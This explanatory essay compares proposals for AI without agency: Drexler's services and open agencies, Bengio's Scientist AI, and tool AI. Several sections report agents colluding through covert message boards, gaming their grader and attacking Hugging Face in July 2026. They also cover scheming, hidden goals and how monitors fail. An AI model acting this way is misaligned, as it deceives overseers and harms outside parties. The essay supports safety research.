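# Eric Drexler's AI services, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI and other proposals for AI without agency

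## Drexler's AI services and open agencies

Several researchers hold that very capable artificial intelligence need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. Much of the older writing on AI risk concerns an extreme case, the unitary agent, which is one system that plans, acts and improves itself in pursuit of broad, lasting goals. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that many bounded AI services could supply whatever people might want from such a system. He later described "open agencies", in which separate AI systems propose, assess and carry out plans while people choose among them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI in 2025, a design for a system that explains data and estimates probabilities without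 pursuing goals. The physicist Max Tegmark and others call for tool AI, which stays under human direction because its makers withhold autonomy, generality or high capability.

The case for avoiding agents starts from instrumental goals, which are goals that serve as steps toward other goals. Staying in operation helps with almost any aim, because a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Knowledge and control over one's surroundings help too. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio points out that a system can behave as if it had the goal of survival even if nobody gave it that goal. Narrow aims can also give rise to instrumental goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that a machine could pursue the best possible chess by turning every resource within reach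 into chess computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five goals that a wide range of agents would share: to survive, to keep their present goals, to become more intelligent, to develop better technology and to acquire resources.

An old proposal for getting the benefit of a superintelligent system without this danger is to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The usual objection is that an oracle with goals of its own could still act on the world by deceiving the people who read its answers, and that several oracles couldn't be used to check one another because they would collude. Drexler disputes that they would collude, and an incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on this question.

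### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, when he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It responds to a debate that goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Most later accounts describe this process as happening inside one agent that rewrites itself. Drexler accepts that the explosion could happen but argues that it does not require such an agent.

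Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, a little at a time. These tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. He concludes that people will gradually automate all of AI research too, and that each round of automation will speed up the next because the research produces better AI.

Anyone who fears a superintelligent agent already accepts something close to the first premise, so the argument is hard to reject. But it doesn't settle whether the system doing the automated research would itself be an agent. Drexler points out that designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a better network architecture and designing a chip are loosely connected jobs, and that none of them requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers already had systems that searched for better architectures and training algorithms,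 although people still had to define the space to search. Drexler expects the human share of the work to move gradually from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results.

Drexler also argues that a system would have to be good at AI development before it could rewrite itself into a superintelligence. Its developers would therefore have a powerful development tool before they had a dangerous agent. They could use that tool in ordinary research, where they can inspect and test each part. Putting the whole process inside one opaque system would be harder and bring them no benefit.

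He calls the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The services become comprehensive because they include the development of new services. When someone needs a capability that does not yet exist, development services build a system that has it. Drexler summarized this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that January.

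The model relies on a distinction between learning and competence. AI developers routinely separate the two. They train a system, freeze it, test it and release that version, which need not contain the machinery that trained it. It is natural to picture an intelligent machine that changes as it works, because a person learns and acts with the same brain.

### What translation shows

Language translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. A perfect translator would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and history, law, sport and human motives to translate other texts. Google's systems at the time were early steps toward such a translator. One network handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), no more than a model for a single pair used, and its performance came reasonably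 close to that of the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever the language, which suggests that the network had learned to represent meaning largely independently of language.

A translation system with broad knowledge still has a narrow task, which ends once it has produced the translated text. Drexler argues that pursuing instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or guarding against shutdown, would not help it translate the sentence at hand. A developer who optimises for quality and efficiency will tend to remove computation spent on anything else, so he expects strong optimisation to narrow what a system does. But he warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if used by an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint.

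The translation example shows that knowledge of the world does not by itself produce goals in the world. It gives weaker support to the idea that a bounded task guarantees bounded behaviour, because a translation system receives one input, produces one output and has no tools, so it has little opportunity to do anything else. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. A task that takes days and involves software tools and internet access may not resemble it.

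Drexler thinks instrumental goals would persist in a world of AI services. Competition among firms would still push the whole economy toward better technology, more capable AI and more resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent.

### Safety features and conceded risks

CAIS gets its safety from how people divide up the work, first by separating development from use. A translation service has no tools for building AI systems, and the development service that produced it does not act in the outside world, so neither can transform itself in the open-ended way that makes a unitary agent hard to predict. Because the product does not change itself, developers can test it before release and reuse components that have proved reliable. They can also limit each component's knowledge, size, memory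 between tasks and computing resources without understanding its inner workings.

The second source of safety is rivalry between AI systems. Drexler suggests having some systems propose solutions and others look for faults, with developers giving the critics objectives opposed to those of the proposers. Engineers already do something similar when they send important designs to independent reviewers and hire "red teams" to attack them.

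Drexler says that these measures reduce the problem of controlling AGI without solving it. Section 14 of the 2019 report lists what could still go wrong. People could use development services to build the self-modifying agents that CAIS makes unnecessary, and elsewhere he judges that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. Criminals and hostile states could use services to do harm. Legitimate services could disrupt employment, privacy or military security, and services that people enjoy could addict or mislead them. The last item bears most directly on the design itself, because services that interact with one another could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler sees no bright line between agents and non-agents, and asks for further study of the conditions under which this would happen.

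The 2019 slides describe CAIS as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI development already produces task-focused services and can continue to do so up to superintelligent levels. The prescriptive claim is that developers should deliberately stay on this path, and Drexler thinks they are more likely to do so because it doesn't require them to slow down. He considers a unitary agent unnecessary, but he doesn't recommend a world without agents. He counts a self-driving car as an agent, and CAIS includes the service of developing stable agents for particular tasks.

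### From separate systems to separate roles

A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Such models use one network for a broad range of tasks, whereas the 2019 report described translation, theorem proving and aircraft design as tasks for substantially distinct systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler concedes that the technology had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but maintains that the abstract model of how people develop and organise AI still fits quite well.

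His Open Agency Model, which he set out in a 2023 post, fits that changed technology better. It starts from the fact that language models generate many different outputs on request and that users throw most of them away. Drexler proposes to use them for planning in the same spirit, and his own small example, travel planning, shows the sequence:

1. A person states a goal, say a week in Lisbon in May, with a budget and perhaps a sketch of the kind of trip they have in mind. The goal is an input to the planning models, and the person can change it by writing a different one.
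2. Several generative models, or one model run several times, draw up different itineraries.
3. Other models compare the itineraries and criticise them. One critic might check the prices, another the connections. A plan that comes with a poor explanation is a good candidate for rejection.
4. The person reads the surviving options and chooses one, or asks for more.
5. Task-focused agents make the reservations within the budget and the dates. Separate monitoring compares results with the plan, and if a flight disappears the person gets revised options.

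Drexler proposes open agencies mainly for large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning, management, execution and audit. He accepts a single agent for quick, narrow tasks like driving or playing a board game. An open agency is expected to be safer because one component has to pass the plan to another in a form that the second can act on and that a person can, with some caveats, read. A unitary agent can form a plan internally and conceal it. Drexler still sees a threat from dangerous agents emerging elsewhere, and thinks that guarding against it may require coordination among people that is hard to achieve.

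In a large change from 2019, the post notes that the architecture defines roles and relationships without specifying which systems fill them. A single very capable model could propose the plans, criticise them and carry them out. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on specialised systems, but its checks may depend on copies of the system they are checking.

David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, used a similar name for a more formal scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Under this scheme, people would use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world, then prove mathematically that a system avoids catastrophic outcomes within that simulation. Drexler's model relies on competing proposals and human choice, and requires no such proof. Dalrymple has since replaced his draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

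Drexler is now at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and publishes mainly through a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In his 2025 essays there, he continues to argue for specialisation. "Orchestrating Intelligence", published in June, argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. Other essays are about relations between states. In one, he argues against staking the future on winning an AI arms race, because radical uncertainty about military AI favours security through cooperation. In another, he considers how to use strategic pressure to overcome barriers to agreements that benefit both sides.

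### Would the systems collude?

Both CAIS and open agencies depend on AI systems that check other AI systems, and these checks are worth little if proposers and critics can collude to deceive their users. In Section 20 of the 2019 report, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", Drexler writes that collusion is easier among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly, see what the others do, know that they share this situation, and can succeed without everyone's help. Collusion becomes fragile when these conditions are reversed.

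He then argues that good engineering reverses them anyway. Developers who want the best answer will ask several different systems. They will use varied critics to catch bad answers, and any one of these critics could expose a deception. They will use fixed systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next, and give each only the information its task requires. Some theorists reply that superintelligent systems would infer one another's existence and coordinate without communicating. Drexler answers that such systems would also infer the existence of critics unlike themselves, and would correctly conclude that a joint deception would probably fail.

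Bengio expects the opposite. He argues that when reward-seeking agents have overlapping goals, it is rational for them to communicate and collaborate. The two positions are compatible in theory, because diverse systems with opposed objectives would have few shared goals to collaborate on. They differ on what developers will build in practice.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of which can't be solved in the intended way. The company meant the agents to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages through shared infrastructure. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five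 days, mostly about how to fool the program they expected to grade them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the grading worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

| Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion | The July 2026 agents |
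|---|---|
| Many actors | Met: about 1,200 |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Not met: about 700 were enough |
| Different histories, opposed objectives | Not met: about 95% ran on one model, and they shared an aim |
| One-off decisions, mostly hidden from other actors | Not met: many ran for days and read the same messages |
| No common knowledge of the situation | Intended by OpenAI, lost once the agents found the message board |

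The agents met only the condition about numbers, which does little to prevent collusion by itself. A large group makes collusion harder when every member has to take part, but when only some are needed, extra members just provide more labour. The incident therefore does not refute Drexler's conditional claim, which also concerns systems that answer questions rather than agents with tools and long runs. Nobody had set up critics with opposed objectives either. The copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. In Drexler's arrangement, one such critic could have blocked the plan, but these agents were peers on a message board, and its refusal did not stop any of the others.

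The word "readily" is harder to defend, because Drexler assumes that developers can control what information reaches their systems, and that control failed. On 6 July, before the main runs, OpenAI replaced the infrastructure that earlier agents were using to leave messages, which erased everything on it. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had set up new message boards. Drexler's expectation that diversity comes naturally also looks doubtful, since OpenAI ran one model thousands of times for the ordinary purpose of testing it. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood cryptic, short messages at once, and suggest that being copies of the same or similar systems may have helped.

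Competition did little to divide the agents. Each had its own task and score, yet some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own result to learn something useful to the rest. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain this, but the question was outside the scope of the inquiry. Coordination sometimes broke down. Agents overrode each other's work, and after a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Most of the activity ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs suddenly halted for reasons the investigators could not determine.

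The investigators' own method raises a particular problem for open agencies. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although the same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. As a reviewer, the model acted as a critic, with separate instructions and no part in the original task. The 2023 post calls for diverse critics and independent evaluation, but it does not specify which systems should fill the roles or how different two systems must be to count as independent. Section 20 more specifically favours actors with different histories and objectives. A critic that differs in these ways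 from the system it reviews is less likely to share its failings.

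## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Drexler's arrangements need critics that people can trust, and the July 2026 incident showed how readily systems trained to get results can end up working together. Bengio wants to address this from training onward, by building a predictor that has no goals of its own and therefore no reason to deceive the people who consult it or side with the systems it checks.

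### Where unintended goals come from

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces unintended goals to the two main methods for training today's models. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. People have goals, and some people lie or resist control, so a model that continues their text well also learns to imitate such behaviour. The prompt influences what kind of person the model imitates, and developers can't anticipate every prompt.

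Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of, or for completing tasks. The reward only approximates what they want, and a more capable system can find more ways to earn it without doing what they want. In the extreme case, the system takes control of the reward. Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub performs tricks for the fish, but a grown grizzly can take it. A system that stood to gain from taking control of its reward would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, and to behave well until it was able to stop them. The agents of July 2026 tried to fool their grader, which fits the milder problem of earning reward without doing what developers want.

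If this diagnosis is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because a system with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well in them.

### The 2025 design

Scientist AI originally had two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, in the form of statements about causes and effects, and weighs each theory by its simplicity and its fit. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation in words. In symbols, with T for a theory, L for its length in bits and D for the data, the weight of a theory is

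P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T)

and the answer is

P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T).

The first line gives more weight to short theories and to theories that make the observed data likely. The second uses these weights to average the probabilities that the theories give to Y. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 60 percent chance of damaging the liver and the other gives it no chance. The weighted average is 30 percent. Ordinary training could settle on either theory, and if it settled on the second and that theory was wrong, the system would confidently call the drug safe.

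Nobody can carry out this sum over all possible theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate it. The world model can generate much of the network's training data by simulating cases. Bengio and colleagues point to Go, whose rules fit on a page although strong play takes a large network. If the world is similar, real data only has to be sufficient to identify its rules, and more computing power will bring the network closer to the one correct answer. By early 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

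A theory could also fit the data and contain a hidden agenda, a worry that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016. Bengio and colleagues reply that describing an agenda takes extra bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability (its weight before any data), so ten bits divide it by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for accurate prediction.

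This calculation compares a theory with the same theory plus an agenda. It is weaker against short theories that produce agents as a by-product, as the laws of physics eventually produced people, because such theories don't have to describe the agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a reply that also covers this case. A system can take seriously the theory that a malicious agent is at work without being that agent. A system that took this theory seriously would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent would cause, so any safety check that relied on its estimates would become stricter.

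### From source to answer in three stages

The 2026 paper turns the earlier sketch into a list of requirements. The design's central component is the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. The rest of the system prepares the data, trains the Predictor and selects which answers to release.

A process called contextualisation prepares the data by sorting every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a statement that someone made, with the speaker, place and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The record "Company X stated that its product is safe" is true whether or not the product is safe. The Predictor has to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

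During training, the system must consider "the product is safe" as one possible explanation of the company's statement, alongside others such as a wish to sell. This gives the Predictor practice at estimating what is true in areas where most of the data is people's statements. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to treat "X is true" as a claim about the world rather than as "a well-informed person would say X". They propose testing this with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a statement.

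The Predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example when the data is thin. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes explanations made up of intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several explanations. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

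A scaffold of ordinary code passes questions to the Predictor and applies a guardrail before releasing any answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the user sees that figure and if the user sees nothing. Releasing the figure carries a 30 percent chance of harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

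The guardrail compares the two cases by their log-odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If we assume a 1 percent chance of harm without an answer, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The guardrail can run the same check on another system's actions. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch, while the Predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. They treat this check as one layer of protection, alongside limits on permissions, independent verification and monitoring that the agent cannot reach.

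### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant when it never uses the real-world effects of a system's answers as a signal for changing or selecting the system. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions. None of them may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on the actual, predicted or desired effects of people using its answers.

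The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasts that depart from the evidence, but never for the events it forecasts. Developers may record what happens after deployment and add those records to the data for a new training run. They must not select the version whose effects they like best, which rules out the common commercial practice of choosing the version users prefer.

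Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Let Q be a Predictor, σQ the Predictor relabelled to match, and J the training loss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, J(σQ) = J(Q) and a training step from σQ to σQ′ has the same probability as a step from Q to Q′. Such training cannot favour one future over another with the same prior probability.

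In a simple example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast can shift the odds of each move. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −10. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They prove that the ideal posterior has the symmetry, but they require it only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. It is also unsettled how closely the mathematical condition matches the plain-language rule.

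### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops short of that, so the safety argument is about imperfect Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a limit set by the designers. They consider harms that take many coordinated errors, such as an escape from human oversight. Their main theorem is

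probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

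| Premise or result | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if a suitable C_bad exists | Proved, in a few lines of algebra |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the number of errors that must coincide |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any training signal that favours danger |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior and understands questions as intended | Assumed, with informal support |
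| With ideal probabilities, the guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed; designers must check it for each use |

The paper reports no measurements of any of these and states that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", which include the two arguments in the middle of the table.

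Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for a small R_shell with a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure as a rough guide to scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

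The assumption that the errors are independent is weak, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A network that underrates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault, which might not be rare. According to a caveat in the paper's appendix, harmful errors can be much less rare than estimated if they lie along directions in which Predictors commonly vary.

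Checking the claim would also be difficult. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them reveals little about the bands where trained Predictors end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling methods from statistical physics and deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors. A search that found many in one band would show that R_shell is not small, but failing to find any would not prove that it is.

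### Three objections and the replies

A forecast can change the event it describes. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for making a forecast come true, but there can still be several forecasts that would each come true if announced. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a reassuring forecast might have kept it open.

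In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This fails if the data makes that situation impossible, because the probability is then undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. The 2026 design instead requires that the Predictor still make the same forecast after taking the forecast's release into account. If several forecasts meet this requirement, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. The network no longer makes the choice, but whoever writes the criteria gains the power to decide which future to encourage.

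Another objection is that training could produce a hidden optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden optimiser could do serious harm only by making the guardrail miss danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, and that training does not favour the few networks that do this. The bound is meant to cover such a network however it arose.

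The reply is stronger against an optimiser that arises by accident than against one that training favours because it helps prediction. Training routinely finds networks that are extremely rare among random ones, because they lower the loss. Forecasting what companies and governments will do requires some model of how they plan, so training could well favour networks with general planning machinery. That machinery would become dangerous only if it served a goal of the network's own, and consequence-invariant training never rewards the network for using it that way. The theorem does not settle whether this could happen anyway, because that is a question about the size of C_bad, which the theorem takes as given.

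The third objection concerns beliefs that the model cannot put into words. This is part of a general problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, in which a network may represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer helps because it must state the claims it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for those claims feed into the answer. An explanation that merely sounds good should therefore produce inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since some internal representations may have no equivalent in language. They argue that the guarantee doesn't need a full solution because a hidden belief becomes dangerous only through a pattern of bad estimates, so the guarantee still depends on the bound.

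### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate manipulation of the prior or the dataset, and questions crafted to mislead the Predictor. It measures danger by the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal would not count. It also leaves open whether a series of answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a serious risk.

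Training the Predictor to be honest does not prevent misuse, which is a large gap. LawZero says its training avoids producing a sycophant or a schemer, but does not produce a saint. In the toxin example, the Predictor answered the question, and only the guardrail kept the answer from the user. Someone who obtained the Predictor without the guardrail would get honest answers about making toxins.

The argument does not cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, although LawZero describes agentic extensions as part of its current research. It also does not show that several Predictors remain safe when they interact. This matters for the 2025 proposal to have one Scientist AI check another, since two copies with the same training could miss the same danger, as could the critics in an open agency.

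### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero did not state the size of the donation.

The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models located it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance imitated dropout, a technique developers have used in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise that it is being trained. A hidden optimiser with that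 ability could behave differently after training. The experiment does not show that a Scientist AI would contain a hidden optimiser.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the guardrail is meant to attach to existing models, and one staff member envisages working with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. The 2025 paper's short-term plan was to make such a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. The 2026 argument would not apply to a guardrail made that way, because that argument requires a Predictor trained from scratch on contextualised data alone.

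## What "non-agentic" means in each proposal

The idea of tool AI is older than Drexler's services or Bengio's Predictor. It comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the institute. The institute studied how to give a superintelligent agent goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that it had neglected tool AI, a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

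In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can have the system display the action instead of executing it. Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he understood as agents with their own goals. A tool might misread a question, but it would have no reason to trick anyone because it would have no overall goal.

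Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a program can do harm just by displaying a plan, because it needs some rule for choosing how to explain the plan. Suppose the rule favors explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient is certain to die soon. In response, the patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the rule instead favors explanations that lead to good outcomes, the program may tell useful lies.

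Yudkowsky also doubted that planning is a simple calculation. After researchers proved that some positions of the Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, it took another 15 years to find a program that solves every position in 20. A planner that beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would be choosing what to try next long before it displayed anything, so Karnofsky's separation is clear for the final act but much less clear for the search before it.

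### The return of tool AI

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has brought the term "tool AI" back into public debate. At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he argued against building AGI and for using tool AI to benefit society, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He also attacks the idea of an AGI race with China in his essay *The Hopium Wars*. One reader objected that, as the essay uses the term, an agent working independently would count as a tool as long as somebody could control it.

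Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gives a fuller definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where tool AI combines narrow AI, general-purpose AI at roughly the human level, and guaranteed control. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he described today's tools more simply, as systems that "sit there until you ask them to do something". The two descriptions don't quite match, because the essay's examples of tool AI include narrow, controllable agents.

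Aguirre considers AI dangerous when it combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at them). A Go program can play far better than any person and still be safe because it does nothing else. A chatbot can be general and capable but wait for instructions. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three properties at a high level. Judging by the agents of July 2026, the gap between AI and humans seems to have narrowed.

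Tegmark described such a scheme before Aguirre did, suggesting at a conference in Paris the previous month that the A in AGI should stand for "autonomous", as The Guardian's *I met the godfathers of AI in Paris* (2025) reports. Bengio and colleagues credit their three-part account of agency to Tegmark and to a 2024 workshop talk by the computer scientist David Krueger. They also cite Krueger for the claim that removing one part would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Krueger therefore seems to have had the general idea first, and Tegmark the version built on autonomy.

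### What each design removes

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, which they call pillars. The first is affordances, the range of actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent, while a program with internet access has many. The second is goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. The third is intelligence, which covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Their design keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and limits affordances by letting the system output only probabilities. In theory, removing one pillar should be enough, so the limit on affordances is an additional safeguard.

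The Scientist AI proposal defines goal-directedness broadly enough that even a slight preference counts. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match the evidence has none, but it gains a preference if its developers give one category twice the weight. By this standard, a cancer-screening program that treats a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm is slightly goal-directed. So is Scientist AI's guardrail, which is designed to prefer less harm to more. The claim that Scientist AI has no goals therefore applies only to the Predictor, because the complete system has goals that people wrote into its code.

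In Aguirre's terms, Scientist AI would count as a tool because it is intelligent and general but has little autonomy. But many tools would fail Bengio's test. A chatbot that responds only when prompted has little autonomy, even if its training has given it the goal of pleasing users. Aguirre's requirement of guaranteed control might exclude such a chatbot, but only if developers could detect the goal.

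Drexler's proposal removes the least agency from individual systems. His limits on tasks and roles leave room for bounded agents and for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Bengio regards this kind of training as a main source of unintended goals. Drexler replies that the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system, and the resulting system need not seek reward, just as a translation model trained to score well need not seek a high score. He accepts that systems trained this way can still be dangerous. The July 2026 agents did pursue their scores, so a system may still seek reward, at least if its tasks are not tightly bounded.

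All these proposals assume that intelligence can be separated from agency. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is good evidence for this, since it greatly helps biologists without pursuing any goal. Bengio and colleagues add that a scientist can model how people behave without being an agent of the kind under study. But the separation is easy to undo. They note that a language model trained only to predict text has no goals in their sense, yet people can use it to pursue a goal by describing it in the prompt and acting on the output.

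*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposes another use for a predictor of this kind. The user chooses the prompt so that the most likely continuation is valuable, such as a paper that a careful human researcher would write. The main danger is that the model may predict that a malicious AI wrote the text, and produce what that AI would write. Bengio's Predictor avoids this problem by estimating whether a statement is true instead of continuing a text.

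| | Drexler's services and open agencies | Scientist AI | Tool AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it withholds | One system with broad, lasting goals | Goals in the Predictor, and most affordances | At least one of high autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| Agents it allows | Agents for bounded tasks | Agents built around the Predictor or checked by it | Narrow, controllable agents |
| Reinforcement learning | Allowed | Excluded from the Predictor's training if it rewards real-world outcomes | Not ruled out |
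| What has to be non-agentic | The arrangement as a whole | The Predictor | Each system in use |

### Advice that changes what people do

A system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who follow it. Drexler distinguishes between two ways of optimising advice. Suppose that a plan p has value V(p) if the client carries it out and no value otherwise, and that the adviser presents it with a message m. An adviser optimised for results chooses p and m to maximise

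P(client accepts | p, m) × V(p).

An adviser optimised for results conditional on acceptance chooses p to maximise V(p) alone.

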